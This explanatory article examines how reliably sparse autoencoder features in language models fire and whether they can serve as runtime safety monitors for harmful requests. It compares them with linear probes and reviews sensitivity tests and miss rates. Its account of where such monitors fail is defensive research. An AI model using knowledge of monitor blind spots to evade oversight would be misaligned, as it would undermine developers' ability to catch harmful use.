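# How reliably sparse autoencoder features fire, and whether that is enough for safety monitoring

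## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what it means for it to fire

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. These vectors carry what the model has computed about the text so far, but people can't read them directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features seem to stand for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a piece of code or a harmful request. If a feature for harmful requests fired, or became active, on every harmful request, a developer could monitor it while the model runs and raise an alarm each time it does. How well this would work depends largely on how often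 the feature fails to fire on a harmful request.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

A single neuron, one of the units whose values make up a layer's activations, can respond to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The directions can overlap a little without much confusion because any one text involves few of the possible concepts. If this is right, the concepts are present in the layer's activations but don't line up with single neurons, and it takes a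 second network to find them.

Researchers challenged that account in autumn 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has two unrelated triggers but one output: it adds "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In a sceptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost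 unchanged. Within each of four model families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 as in the smallest. This dispute is about whether anyone needs an SAE to interpret a model, which is a separate question from how reliably an SAE's features fire.

### The autoencoder

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the SAE as a pair of functions. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

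z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying it by x and adding the bias b_enc gives every feature a score, and the function σ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder takes the features with nonzero scores, multiplies each one's direction by its activation, sums the results, and adds the constant vector b_dec.

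Nobody supplies the concepts in advance. Training runs over a large collection of activation vectors and adjusts the weights to lower a loss, typically of this form:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalises using many features, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The most direct choice for S is the number of nonzero entries in z, but most small adjustments of the weights leave that count unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this sum penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so a feature can have a low value even when its concept is clearly present.

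The number of features in the dictionary is the SAE's width, and the average number active on one token is its L0. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, each with an L0 below 300. In the widest one, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. About 65% of the features in the widest SAE were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a different activation rule and some changes to training to cut the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

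### When a feature counts as active

A feature is usually said to be active on an input when its activation is above zero, a convention that *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) states explicitly. The choice of σ determines which scores produce an activation above zero. For example, four features might score 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 on a token.

The ReLU rule keeps every positive score and zeroes the rest, so the first three features fire. But as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain, a feature's score is often slightly positive when its concept is absent. Lowering the bias removes these false positives, but it also lowers every genuine activation. JumpReLU avoids this side effect by giving each feature i its own learned threshold θ_i. It zeroes any score below the threshold and leaves higher scores unchanged. If the third feature has a threshold of 0.5, its score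 of 0.4 becomes zero and the feature does not fire, while a score of 3.0 would stay at 3.0.

TopK keeps only the k highest scores on each token. Gao and colleagues adopted it because it sets L0 directly and needs no sparsity penalty in the loss. With k = 2, only the first two features in the example fire. The third could fire with the same score of 0.4 on a token where fewer than two features scored higher, so whether a TopK feature fires depends on other features' scores as well as its own. Implementations commonly apply a ReLU afterwards so that negative scores among the top k don't count as active. Gao and colleagues found that this step hardly matters at reasonable values of k. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kth highest score is often negative as k grows.

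BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n tokens, so one token can use more than k features and another fewer. Bussmann and colleagues found only one active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. When the model is in use, there is no fixed batch to compare against, so they instead apply one threshold to all features, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive activation from each of several batches.

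None of these rules refers to a concept. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that training a JumpReLU SAE moves θ_i until, for inputs right at the threshold, the reconstruction error that dropping the feature would add balances the penalty λ for keeping it active. That threshold is sensible if the aim is to describe the vector accurately with few features. A developer who wants to catch harmful requests would set it by weighing missed requests against false alarms, and there is no reason to expect the two settings to agree.

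Because a text has many tokens, studies of whole texts also need a rule for when a feature counts as firing on a text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson use a generous standard, counting a feature as having detected a concept in a 128-token snippet if it is active on at least one token.

### How a feature gets its label

Training gives a feature a direction but no name, so researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their published examples from the top 20 texts for each feature, and automated pipelines now have a language model write a description from such passages. To check four of their labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 firings of each feature from 0, for text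 unrelated to the label, to 3, for text that the label fits cleanly. The labels fit strong firings well but weak ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

Careful labelling also means testing a feature on new inputs. Another feature from the same work fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python function. It also fired on the same typo in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on a typo in English prose, so Templeton and colleagues labelled it as a feature for errors in code. They had not shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many features represent different kinds.

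This caution is warranted because the standard procedure cannot reveal a miss. Labels are written and graded using only passages on which the feature fired, so even an obviously harmful request never enters the sample if it leaves the feature at zero. As Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) write in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, activating examples show "what a feature does but not what it fails to do". Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" earned a high automated score, even though it would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on "bus stop" too.

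### Specificity, concept recall and feature sensitivity

Let F be the event that a feature fires on a text, and C the event that a named concept is present in it. Specificity, P(C | F), is the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. Concept recall, P(F | C), is the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. Anthropic defines both quantities this way but calls recall "sensitivity". Recall is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts that contain the concept, including those on which the feature does not fire.

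Feature sensitivity, as Tian and colleagues define it, does without a named concept. It is the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that already make it fire. Huang and colleagues use a version for paraphrases:

S_i = E_{x : A_i(x) = 1} P_{x′ ~ Para(x)} [A_i(x′) = 1]

Here A_i(x) = 1 means feature i fires on text x, and x′ is a random paraphrase of x. In practice, a tester takes texts on which the feature fires, rewords them, and counts how often the feature still fires.

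The three quantities can differ widely. Suppose the strongest examples for a feature are all requests for instructions on building weapons, and a developer labels the feature "harmful request". A test on 10,000 texts might give the following invented counts.

| Kind of text | Texts | Feature fires | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: building weapons | 400 | 372 | 28 |
| Harmful: fraud, stalking, malware and so on | 600 | 28 | 572 |
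| Harmless | 9,000 | 21 | 8,979 |
| All | 10,000 | 421 | 9,579 |

Of the feature's 421 firings, 400 are on harmful requests, so its specificity is 95%. It fires on 400 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so its concept recall is 40%. It fires on 372 of the 400 weapons requests, the kind of text its label is based on, so its feature sensitivity is about 93%. A developer who inspected only the firings would find 19 in 20 correct but would see none of the 600 harmful requests that the feature missed. The 95% also depends on the mix of texts. If harmful requests were rarer than one in ten, the same rate of false alarms would make up a larger share of the firings.

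Most of these misses come from the label. Renaming the feature "request for weapons instructions" raises its recall to 93% without changing the SAE, although specificity drops to 88% because 49 of the 421 firings now fall on something else. The feature still doesn't fire on 28 weapons requests. These misses are a different kind of failure, because the requests resemble the feature's own examples. One known cause of such misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire where a more specific feature fires instead. Tian and colleagues leave labels out of their measurement because a test that starts from a label has trouble separating a poor description from a feature that misses relevant text.

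### Monitors, probes and how to score them

A runtime monitor reads a model's activations during use and flags inputs or outputs for action, such as a refusal or human review. Interest in these monitors has grown as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which leaves less written reasoning to check.

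A single SAE feature can serve as a monitor, and so can a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of raw activations. An SAE probe is a classifier trained on feature activations instead. Gao and colleagues built SAE probes that were close to the smallest possible. For each of 61 labelled datasets, they fitted a logistic classifier to every feature separately and kept the best one. Their classifiers read each feature's score before the activation rule, so they could use information from scores just under the cutoff, which a record of firings omits. Training on labelled examples seems to improve accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons as detectors without any training. These generally found harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained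 on labelled examples.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not give the miss rate at the threshold a monitor uses, because it summarises the ranking across all thresholds. When treated as a yes-or-no alarm, the invented feature in the table has an AUROC of about 0.70 and misses 60% of harmful requests.

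An out-of-distribution test measures how well a detector works on inputs unlike those used to build it, such as text in another language or on a new topic. Templeton and colleagues saw an informal example of this when features from SAEs trained only on text also fired on relevant images.

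## Three views on monitoring models with these features

Researchers disagree about whether a runtime monitor should use SAE features. Some favor features because people can interpret them. Others would train a linear probe on raw activations and keep SAEs for exploratory research. A third group blames missed firings on current training methods and wants developers to measure and fix the problem before relying on any feature. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example by believing that probes work best today but that better training could change this.

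### Build the monitor from features

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues made the case early in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, notes that Anthropic published in October 2024. They trained SAE probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons and compared them with linear probes.

Their first argument is that SAE probes are easier to interpret, because the weights belong to features that a person can look up, whereas a linear probe's weights on raw activations mean little to a reader. One of their classifiers was a small decision tree with three features, which fire on mentions of dangerous pathogens, on how to aerosolise something and on how to keep a pathogen viable. When such a monitor raises an alarm, a reviewer can see which feature triggered it and check whether the alarm is justified. Reading the features can also expose mistakes before deployment. In another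 classifier, a feature that fires on instructions about academic formatting counted heavily towards "harmless", because such instructions mostly accompanied harmless prompts in the synthetic training data.

The second premise is that features exist before anyone has labelled examples, so an SAE's dictionary may already contain one for a danger that nobody has collected data on. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a detector of personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, applies this argument to companies, which may have dozens of rules to enforce and no labelled dataset for most of them. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, offers a harder case. A model might tell people what it thinks is correct, or what it expects them to think is correct. Examples that separate the two may be hard to collect, but someone who could read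 the model's internal concepts might still tell them apart. Someone replying in the same online discussion doubted that this problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

This premise holds better for single features than for SAE probes. A developer can find and monitor a single feature without labels, but an SAE probe must be trained on labelled examples. Goodfire generated synthetic labelled examples for Rakuten.

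Supporters also hope that features carry over to unusual inputs. If a feature tracks a concept rather than particular wording, a classifier that uses it should keep working when the language or format changes. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes outperformed linear probes on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Goodfire found a similar advantage when detectors trained on synthetic messages were applied to real ones, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

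Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They warn that using features adds considerable complexity. For example, the text used to train the SAE and the classifier has to match the chat format that the model learned. They call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters more than the benefits of features. Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability, but it too reports that a smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, matched or beat its SAE probe. Feature monitors could therefore be justified without being the most accurate detectors, if readable alarms, independence from labels or better transfer is worth the extra work.

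### Train a probe on the raw activations

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the opposing case in a March 2025 update. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task. It tested them on detecting harmful requests, including requests that used unfamiliar jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals), because it expected SAEs to have an advantage there. Linear probes did better, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

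The argument is that a monitor has to classify, and a linear probe is trained directly for that task. Running a probe takes little more computation than a weighted sum. An SAE computes its features from the same activation vector that the probe reads, so the features can contain less information about a request than the vector does, but not more. Smith and colleagues tested for such a loss by training linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On unfamiliar inputs, these probes did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

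An SAE probe could still outperform an ordinary probe if using only a few meaningful features kept it from learning spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this benefit in the four settings where they thought it most likely: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and inputs unlike the training data. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best would have overstated their performance. In the first two settings, the researchers therefore chose a method using validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on new data. Having SAE probes available gave no consistent gain, and they did not beat ordinary probes in the other two settings either. The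 features also divided concepts in inconvenient ways. For example, one that seemed to represent living rooms did not fire on the French translation of the phrase.

Ordinary probes can be readable too. An SAE feature had led Kantamneni and colleagues to a spurious pattern in a dataset, and they found the same pattern by running a probe over a large body of text and reading what it scored highest. They still grant that tools for labelling SAE features already exist, and that a set of features can reveal several independent patterns where a probe reveals only the strongest.

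Smith and colleagues are unsure why their SAE probes fell short. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, or it may depend on the labelers' values. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't favor the relevant ones. Better training could improve poorly learned features or add missing ones, but it wouldn't make harmful intent a simpler concept. The team guesses that several of these explanations are true.

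Marks objects that such experiments are weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind update, replied that he had changed his mind because of much more than this experiment, including failures on other tasks, faults such as absorption and low sensitivity, and a shortage of convincing successes. He would have been happy with SAE probes that came close to linear probes, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection limits what the result shows about SAEs in general, but it does little to justify using them in the common case where a developer has labelled examples and must choose a detector. The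 more accurate probe is still the better choice there, regardless of why it is more accurate.

Smith and colleagues still see a use for SAEs in exploratory work, such as debugging a model's mysterious failures, because the features can reveal things nobody thought to look for. While preparing their data, they noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the main comparison, which presumably improved the linear probes too. An SAE can thus help people build a monitor without being part of it. Kantamneni and colleagues also limit their criticism, saying that their work is not "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm".

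### Test each feature and repair the training

Those who favour testing argue that looking at when a feature fires cannot show when it fails to fire. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "harmful request" feature. If it fires on all harmful requests, studying it can show how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on only an arbitrary subset, studying it mainly shows how the model handles that subset. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) worry most about using features to detect behaviours such as deception, where a feature must track the behaviour fully. They suggest that SAE features "may be inherently unreliable classifiers".

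Developers can measure how reliably each feature fires. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's own examples and counted how often the feature fired on them, a method that works for thousands of features. Huang and colleagues estimate that their paraphrase test takes one extra pass over each evaluation set. Some of their SAEs were nearly identical in reconstruction error, sparsity and the number of features that ever fire, and sensitivity was the only measurement they ran that distinguished them. Without a sensitivity test, a developer could not tell which of these SAEs had features that fail to fire more often.

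The next premise is that the misses result from how SAEs work, so better training might remove them. Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to pressure to use few features, and Huang and colleagues attribute other misses to competition for the limited active slots in a TopK SAE. In both accounts, the model's activations can still contain the concept when the feature fails to fire. The proposed remedy is to publish sensitivity scores alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and to change training where the scores are poor.

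It is less clear how hard the repair will be. A training change by Huang and colleagues made rare features more reliable in GPT-2 and slightly more so in a Qwen model, but had almost no effect in Gemma. Chanin and colleagues conclude that choosing a different width or sparsity won't be enough to remove absorption. They suggest sparsity penalties that account for hierarchies among concepts, or a second SAE that breaks the first one's features into parts, but leave both to future work.

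A feature that passes a sensitivity test may still be a poor monitor. The invented weapons feature, for example, would do well on one but miss most harmful requests. A feature can also fail the test without being faulty, because some rare features may respond to wording that a paraphrase removes, as Huang and colleagues note. They leave open whether their more reliable features help in any practical use. The tests may also omit the features that a monitor most needs tested. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply enough examples, and these could easily include a feature for a rare kind of dangerous request.

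### Where the views part

Smith and colleagues give poor sensitivity as one reason for moving to other research, while Huang and colleagues try to fix it. Which response is better depends on the answers to five questions.

**How often do features miss?** An alarm based on a single feature needs that feature to fire on nearly all text like its own examples. If readable features for dangerous requests often failed this test, supporters of feature monitors should give up such alarms. If the features almost always passed, repairing them would be less urgent. Advocates of probes would have less reason to change their view, because a feature that fires reliably on text like its own examples may still not cover the concept the developer cares about.

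One view is that better training can remove the causes of unreliable firing. Smith and colleagues find it extremely hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental ones, but could imagine returning to SAE research after significant progress on the core problems. They saw one hopeful sign in Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified training loss and seem to suffer less from absorption. It would be stronger evidence if a fix made SAE probes as good as linear probes at detecting harmful intent. The case for this view would be weaker if each fix worked only in some models, or replaced one kind of miss with another.

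**Do features still fire reliably on new inputs?** Features did better than raw activations on translated prompts in the Anthropic experiment, but the living-room feature failed in French. Goodfire suggests that its positive result may be due to a larger difference between training and use, a smaller dictionary, a task that labels each token, or the amount of Japanese text. To settle the question, researchers would need to build both kinds of detector from the same examples and fix their thresholds before testing them on new languages and disguises. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for an SAE probe. The researchers choose a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, and they don't use results on altered prompts to build or tune the probe. Advocates of raw activations would have to concede that SAE probes transfer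 better if the probes did better across many tests of this kind. Worse results would remove one of the main reasons supporters give for using SAE probes.

A classifier that reads many features may make up for misses by single ones. Absorption gives some reason to think so, because the specific feature that fires in place of a general one also carries the general concept, and the classifier can read both. If this worked well, a monitor could tolerate unreliable features, and repairing them would matter more for explanation than for detection. But the classifier needs labels, and its alarms become harder to interpret as it uses more features. The case for feature monitors would be weak if it took hundreds of features to match a linear probe. Advocates of probes should change their position if pooled features beat equally well-tuned probes on many datasets. Equal tuning matters because Kantamneni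 and colleagues found that SAE probes gained an advantage when they could read a whole prompt instead of its last token, but much of it disappeared once ordinary probes could do the same.

A monitor that is one safeguard among several can tolerate more misses than one that works alone. Bricken and colleagues are interested in classifiers on a model's internals partly because these may fail on different prompts from those that defeat fine-tuning or a system prompt, so developers could use them together. Likewise, if features caught dangerous requests that a linear probe missed, an advocate of probes would have reason to run both, even if the features were less accurate overall. Evidence that reviewers judge alarms better when they can see which features fired would also favour features, because a comparison of accuracy doesn't measure that benefit. A supporter of feature monitors should switch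 to probes if features missed clearly more of the dangerous requests than probes did, at the number of false alarms reviewers can handle, and if readable alarms did not help reviewers enough to compensate.

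## How often features fire on text like their own examples

Templeton and colleagues described four features from Claude 3 Sonnet in detail, labeled Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. These are among the best-known SAE features. When one of them fired, its concept was usually present. In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson at Anthropic made an early measurement of the features' concept recall, which is how often a feature fires when its concept is present.

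Measuring how often a feature fires on texts about its concept requires a fair sample of those texts. Earlier work had managed this only for concepts that a simple program can recognise, such as DNA sequences. Turner and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate each concept's relevance from 0 to 10. Claude therefore only had to recognise a concept, not think of every way it might come up. Different versions of Claude gave similar ratings, and spot checks by people were reassuring. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature, which left three others.

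These features mostly did not fire anywhere in the snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. The brain sciences feature missed a passage Claude had rated 10, about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature missed a passage about the history of Angkor Wat, and the transit feature missed a discussion of ring roads and tunnel building.

Turner and colleagues then counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 made each feature in the dictionary fire. By this count, the well-known features ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 10%. In a dictionary of a million features, that means about 1,000 to 100,000 features fired on more of the relevant snippets. Many of those would make worse detectors, because a feature that fires on almost any text will catch most relevant snippets but also many irrelevant ones. For example, the feature that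 fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain. The best result came from a feature for the history of tourist attractions, which fired on every snippet rated 9 or higher for that concept, but not on all those with somewhat lower ratings.

Turner and colleagues concluded that several features probably each cover part of a broad concept. They found another feature that fires very close to the word "brain", often where the original brain sciences feature does not. Different groups of relevant snippets also activated different sets of features. If so, the recall of one feature is weak evidence of how well the whole SAE represents a concept. But they could not find interpretable features to account for every clear instance, and they acknowledged that the SAEs might be missing part of Claude's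 knowledge of these topics.

### A test that leaves out the label

The brain sciences feature's label may be too broad, so the missed passage about nerve fibres does not show that the feature is unreliable. If so, the remedy is a better label or more features. But a feature that fails to fire on passages just like its own examples is poorly suited to monitoring, whatever its label.

Tian and colleagues designed their September 2025 test to find such features. They first run a model and its SAE over two million tokens of text and collect 15 passages on which a given feature fires. Each passage contains the token that activates the feature and the ten tokens on either side. Ten passages contain the feature's strongest firings, and the other five are sampled at random, with stronger firings more likely to be chosen.

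Next, they show all 15 passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it to write ten new texts that should make the feature fire. They tell it to keep whatever the passages have in common and to vary only what already varies among them. For example, one feature fires on the word "resource" in code and programming questions. Its examples included a question about a folder in a Java application, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote a new question about configuring a directory in a Python application.

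Finally, they run the new texts through the original model and its SAE. The sensitivity score is the share of them on which the feature fires, so a feature that fires on seven of the ten texts scores 0.7.

This test uses no written description of the feature, so a wrong description cannot cause a low score. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing better descriptions, gives two examples of wrong ones from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. Neuronpedia describes one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it at all. It describes another as third-person singular verbs, but the trigger is the word "Hates" in film titles. A test based on these descriptions would give both features very low scores even if they fired every time on the text they represent.

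Such errors seem to be common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned feature descriptions into search patterns. About half of the descriptions matched their feature almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Tian and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in early trials, where adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

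### What the scores show

The most detailed results come from one SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. This SAE has about a million features, with an average of 107 active on each token. Tian and colleagues scored 2,061 of its features. Most scored well, but the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1.

Some features with high interpretability scores, the usual standard for judging features, still had low sensitivity. For 1,347 of the features, a language model given an automatic description could predict very well where the feature fires, giving an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82, or about one in 16, failed to fire on at least half of the new texts (a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower), and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower.

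Features are also less reliable in wider SAEs. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, the average feature fired on 92–94% of the new texts at a width of 65,000 features, and on 85–87% at a width of one million. The difference remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had more sensitive features.

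The decline with width also appeared in all seven types of SAE tested from SAEBench, a public benchmark, on Gemma 2 and the smaller model Pythia-160M. These included the Matryoshka SAE, which is meant to avoid problems that come with size. Absorption may explain part of the decline, since a wider SAE has more specific features that can fire in place of general ones. The decline creates a trade-off for anyone building an alarm, because a wider SAE is more likely to contain a feature for a particular danger, but its features are less reliable on average.

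These averages are far better than the results for Anthropic's three features. The comparison is loose because the models, SAEs and texts differ, but the gap is consistent with the idea that many misses in the Anthropic test came from labels broader than the features.

### How far to trust the scores

A low sensitivity score could mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare individual texts with real examples of a feature, without telling them where each text came from. All the features had high interpretability scores, and low sensitivity is most surprising in such features. The raters judged 79% of the 62 generated texts on which the feature had not fired to be indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of 24 passages on which the feature does fire. They rated all 16 texts written for other features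 as unrelated or only weakly related.

This is good evidence that most of the misses are real, although the samples are small and one of the study's authors helped with the ratings. Excluding every failed text that raters could tell apart from the real examples would lower the average miss rate in the widest SAEs only from about 14% to 11%, if the same proportion held for all features. This probably overcorrects, because raters could also tell apart 17% of the real passages.

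A feature might still depend on some property of the text that people don't notice. It would then fire consistently on text with that property, and the raters would be wrong to call the texts equivalent. This matters more to a researcher who wants to know what the feature represents than to a developer who uses it as a monitor. The developer chose the feature for the resemblance that people can see, and the monitor has still missed a request even if a hidden property explains why the feature didn't fire.

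Some low scores come from the way the language model wrote the texts. In about 30% of the texts, the part that should activate the feature came after five or fewer tokens, with little context before it. Features failed more often on these texts but still fired on most of them. Eight features had a high interpretability score but a sensitivity of exactly zero. Tian and colleagues suspect that three of these scored zero because their texts began with the intended trigger.

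Ten texts are also too few to judge a single feature. If a feature fires on seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 40% to 89%. A feature that fires on all ten could still miss more than a quarter of similar texts. The uncertainty is probably larger than these figures suggest, because one request produced all ten texts and their wording overlaps somewhat more than that of real examples. To measure a rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, a developer would need around 140 independent texts.

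A feature that truly fires 80% of the time would score 0.5 or lower in about 3% of tests, so some of the 82 features may have scored that low by chance. But it would score 0.2 or lower less than once in 10,000 tests, so chance cannot explain the 23 lowest scores. The averages for whole SAEs are more reliable because they combine hundreds of features.

The choice of features is a more serious limitation. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features from the million-feature SAE and scored 2,061 of them. To qualify, a feature needed at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would have about two, so features for rare dangers could easily be excluded.

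The researchers also required a feature to still fire on at least 90% of its own passages after they had cut them short. This removed even more features, about half of those evaluated at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The filter is sensible because a feature that needs a long context will fail on short new texts even if it is perfectly reliable on long ones. But whether a request is harmful can depend on something said much earlier in a conversation, so the filter may remove some of the features a monitor needs. For 112 smaller SAEs, the researchers report an average sensitivity of 0.83 before this filter and 0.98 after it. The true reliability of an average feature on full-length text could lie between these figures or outside them. The decline with width persisted when the researchers used looser and stricter cutoffs.

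In other respects the test is easy to pass. Most of the passages shown to the language model are those that activate a feature most strongly, so the new texts probably resemble its clearest cases. Any activation above zero also counts as a success. Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations match a feature's label less well than strong ones, so a developer might set an alarm to ignore them. That alarm would miss more than the published scores suggest, and the developer would have to repeat the test at the alarm's threshold to estimate its miss rate.

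The new texts also stay close to the old ones in topic and style, so a high score doesn't show that the feature will fire in another language. Huang and colleagues paraphrased whole texts instead and found unreliable features in TopK SAEs.

### Comparing features with labels made by people

Another way to find misses is to start from data in which people have already marked every instance of a concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. One of their datasets has bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and the other has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

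For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose firings best matched the human labels. They measured the match by the F1 score, which combines specificity and recall:

F1 = 2 × specificity × recall / (specificity + recall)

Low specificity or low recall lowers the F1 score. The hypothetical weapons feature from the first section, with a specificity of 95% and a recall of 40% for harmful requests, would have an F1 score of 0.56. A feature that fired on everything would also score low, because its specificity would be low.

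The more features a search for the best match covers, the more likely one is to fit the labels by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even an SAE with random, untrained weights scored higher as its dictionary grew, so they subtracted its score from the trained SAE's. Trained SAEs still scored clearly higher than untrained ones, especially when a small group of features could represent one attribute. But they scored well below linear probes trained on the same image data, so the matched features missed some of the information that the image models' outputs contained about the attributes.

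A feature may match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object. One feature that matched the label "sports ball" fired most strongly on four images of tennis, one of which showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change a single attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene, then checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Features in trained SAEs often did, while untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, enlarging the dictionary improved the match with human labels up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply.

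An advantage of human labels is that the sample includes images on which the feature does not fire. But this method measures the recall of a concept that people chose, so it has the same ambiguity as the Anthropic test. A feature might fit the labels badly because it represents something slightly different. One group of features appeared to represent orange plumage, but the dataset labels orange on a bird's upper and lower parts separately. Some labels were also wrong. Rare concepts were a problem here too. Some features were matched to purple underparts, but none of the images that activated them most strongly showed a bird with purple underparts. The researchers think the SAE had seen too few examples to learn the concept.

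The dictionaries in this work had at most 4,096 features, and results for images may not carry over to text. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports a small test in a language model. It identifies a group of features for each part of speech, such as nouns, and checks them on new text with reliable grammatical labels. At least one feature in the group usually fired on 95% or more of the relevant words. But the groups also fired on many words that were other parts of speech, and high recall is easy when only one of several features has to fire.

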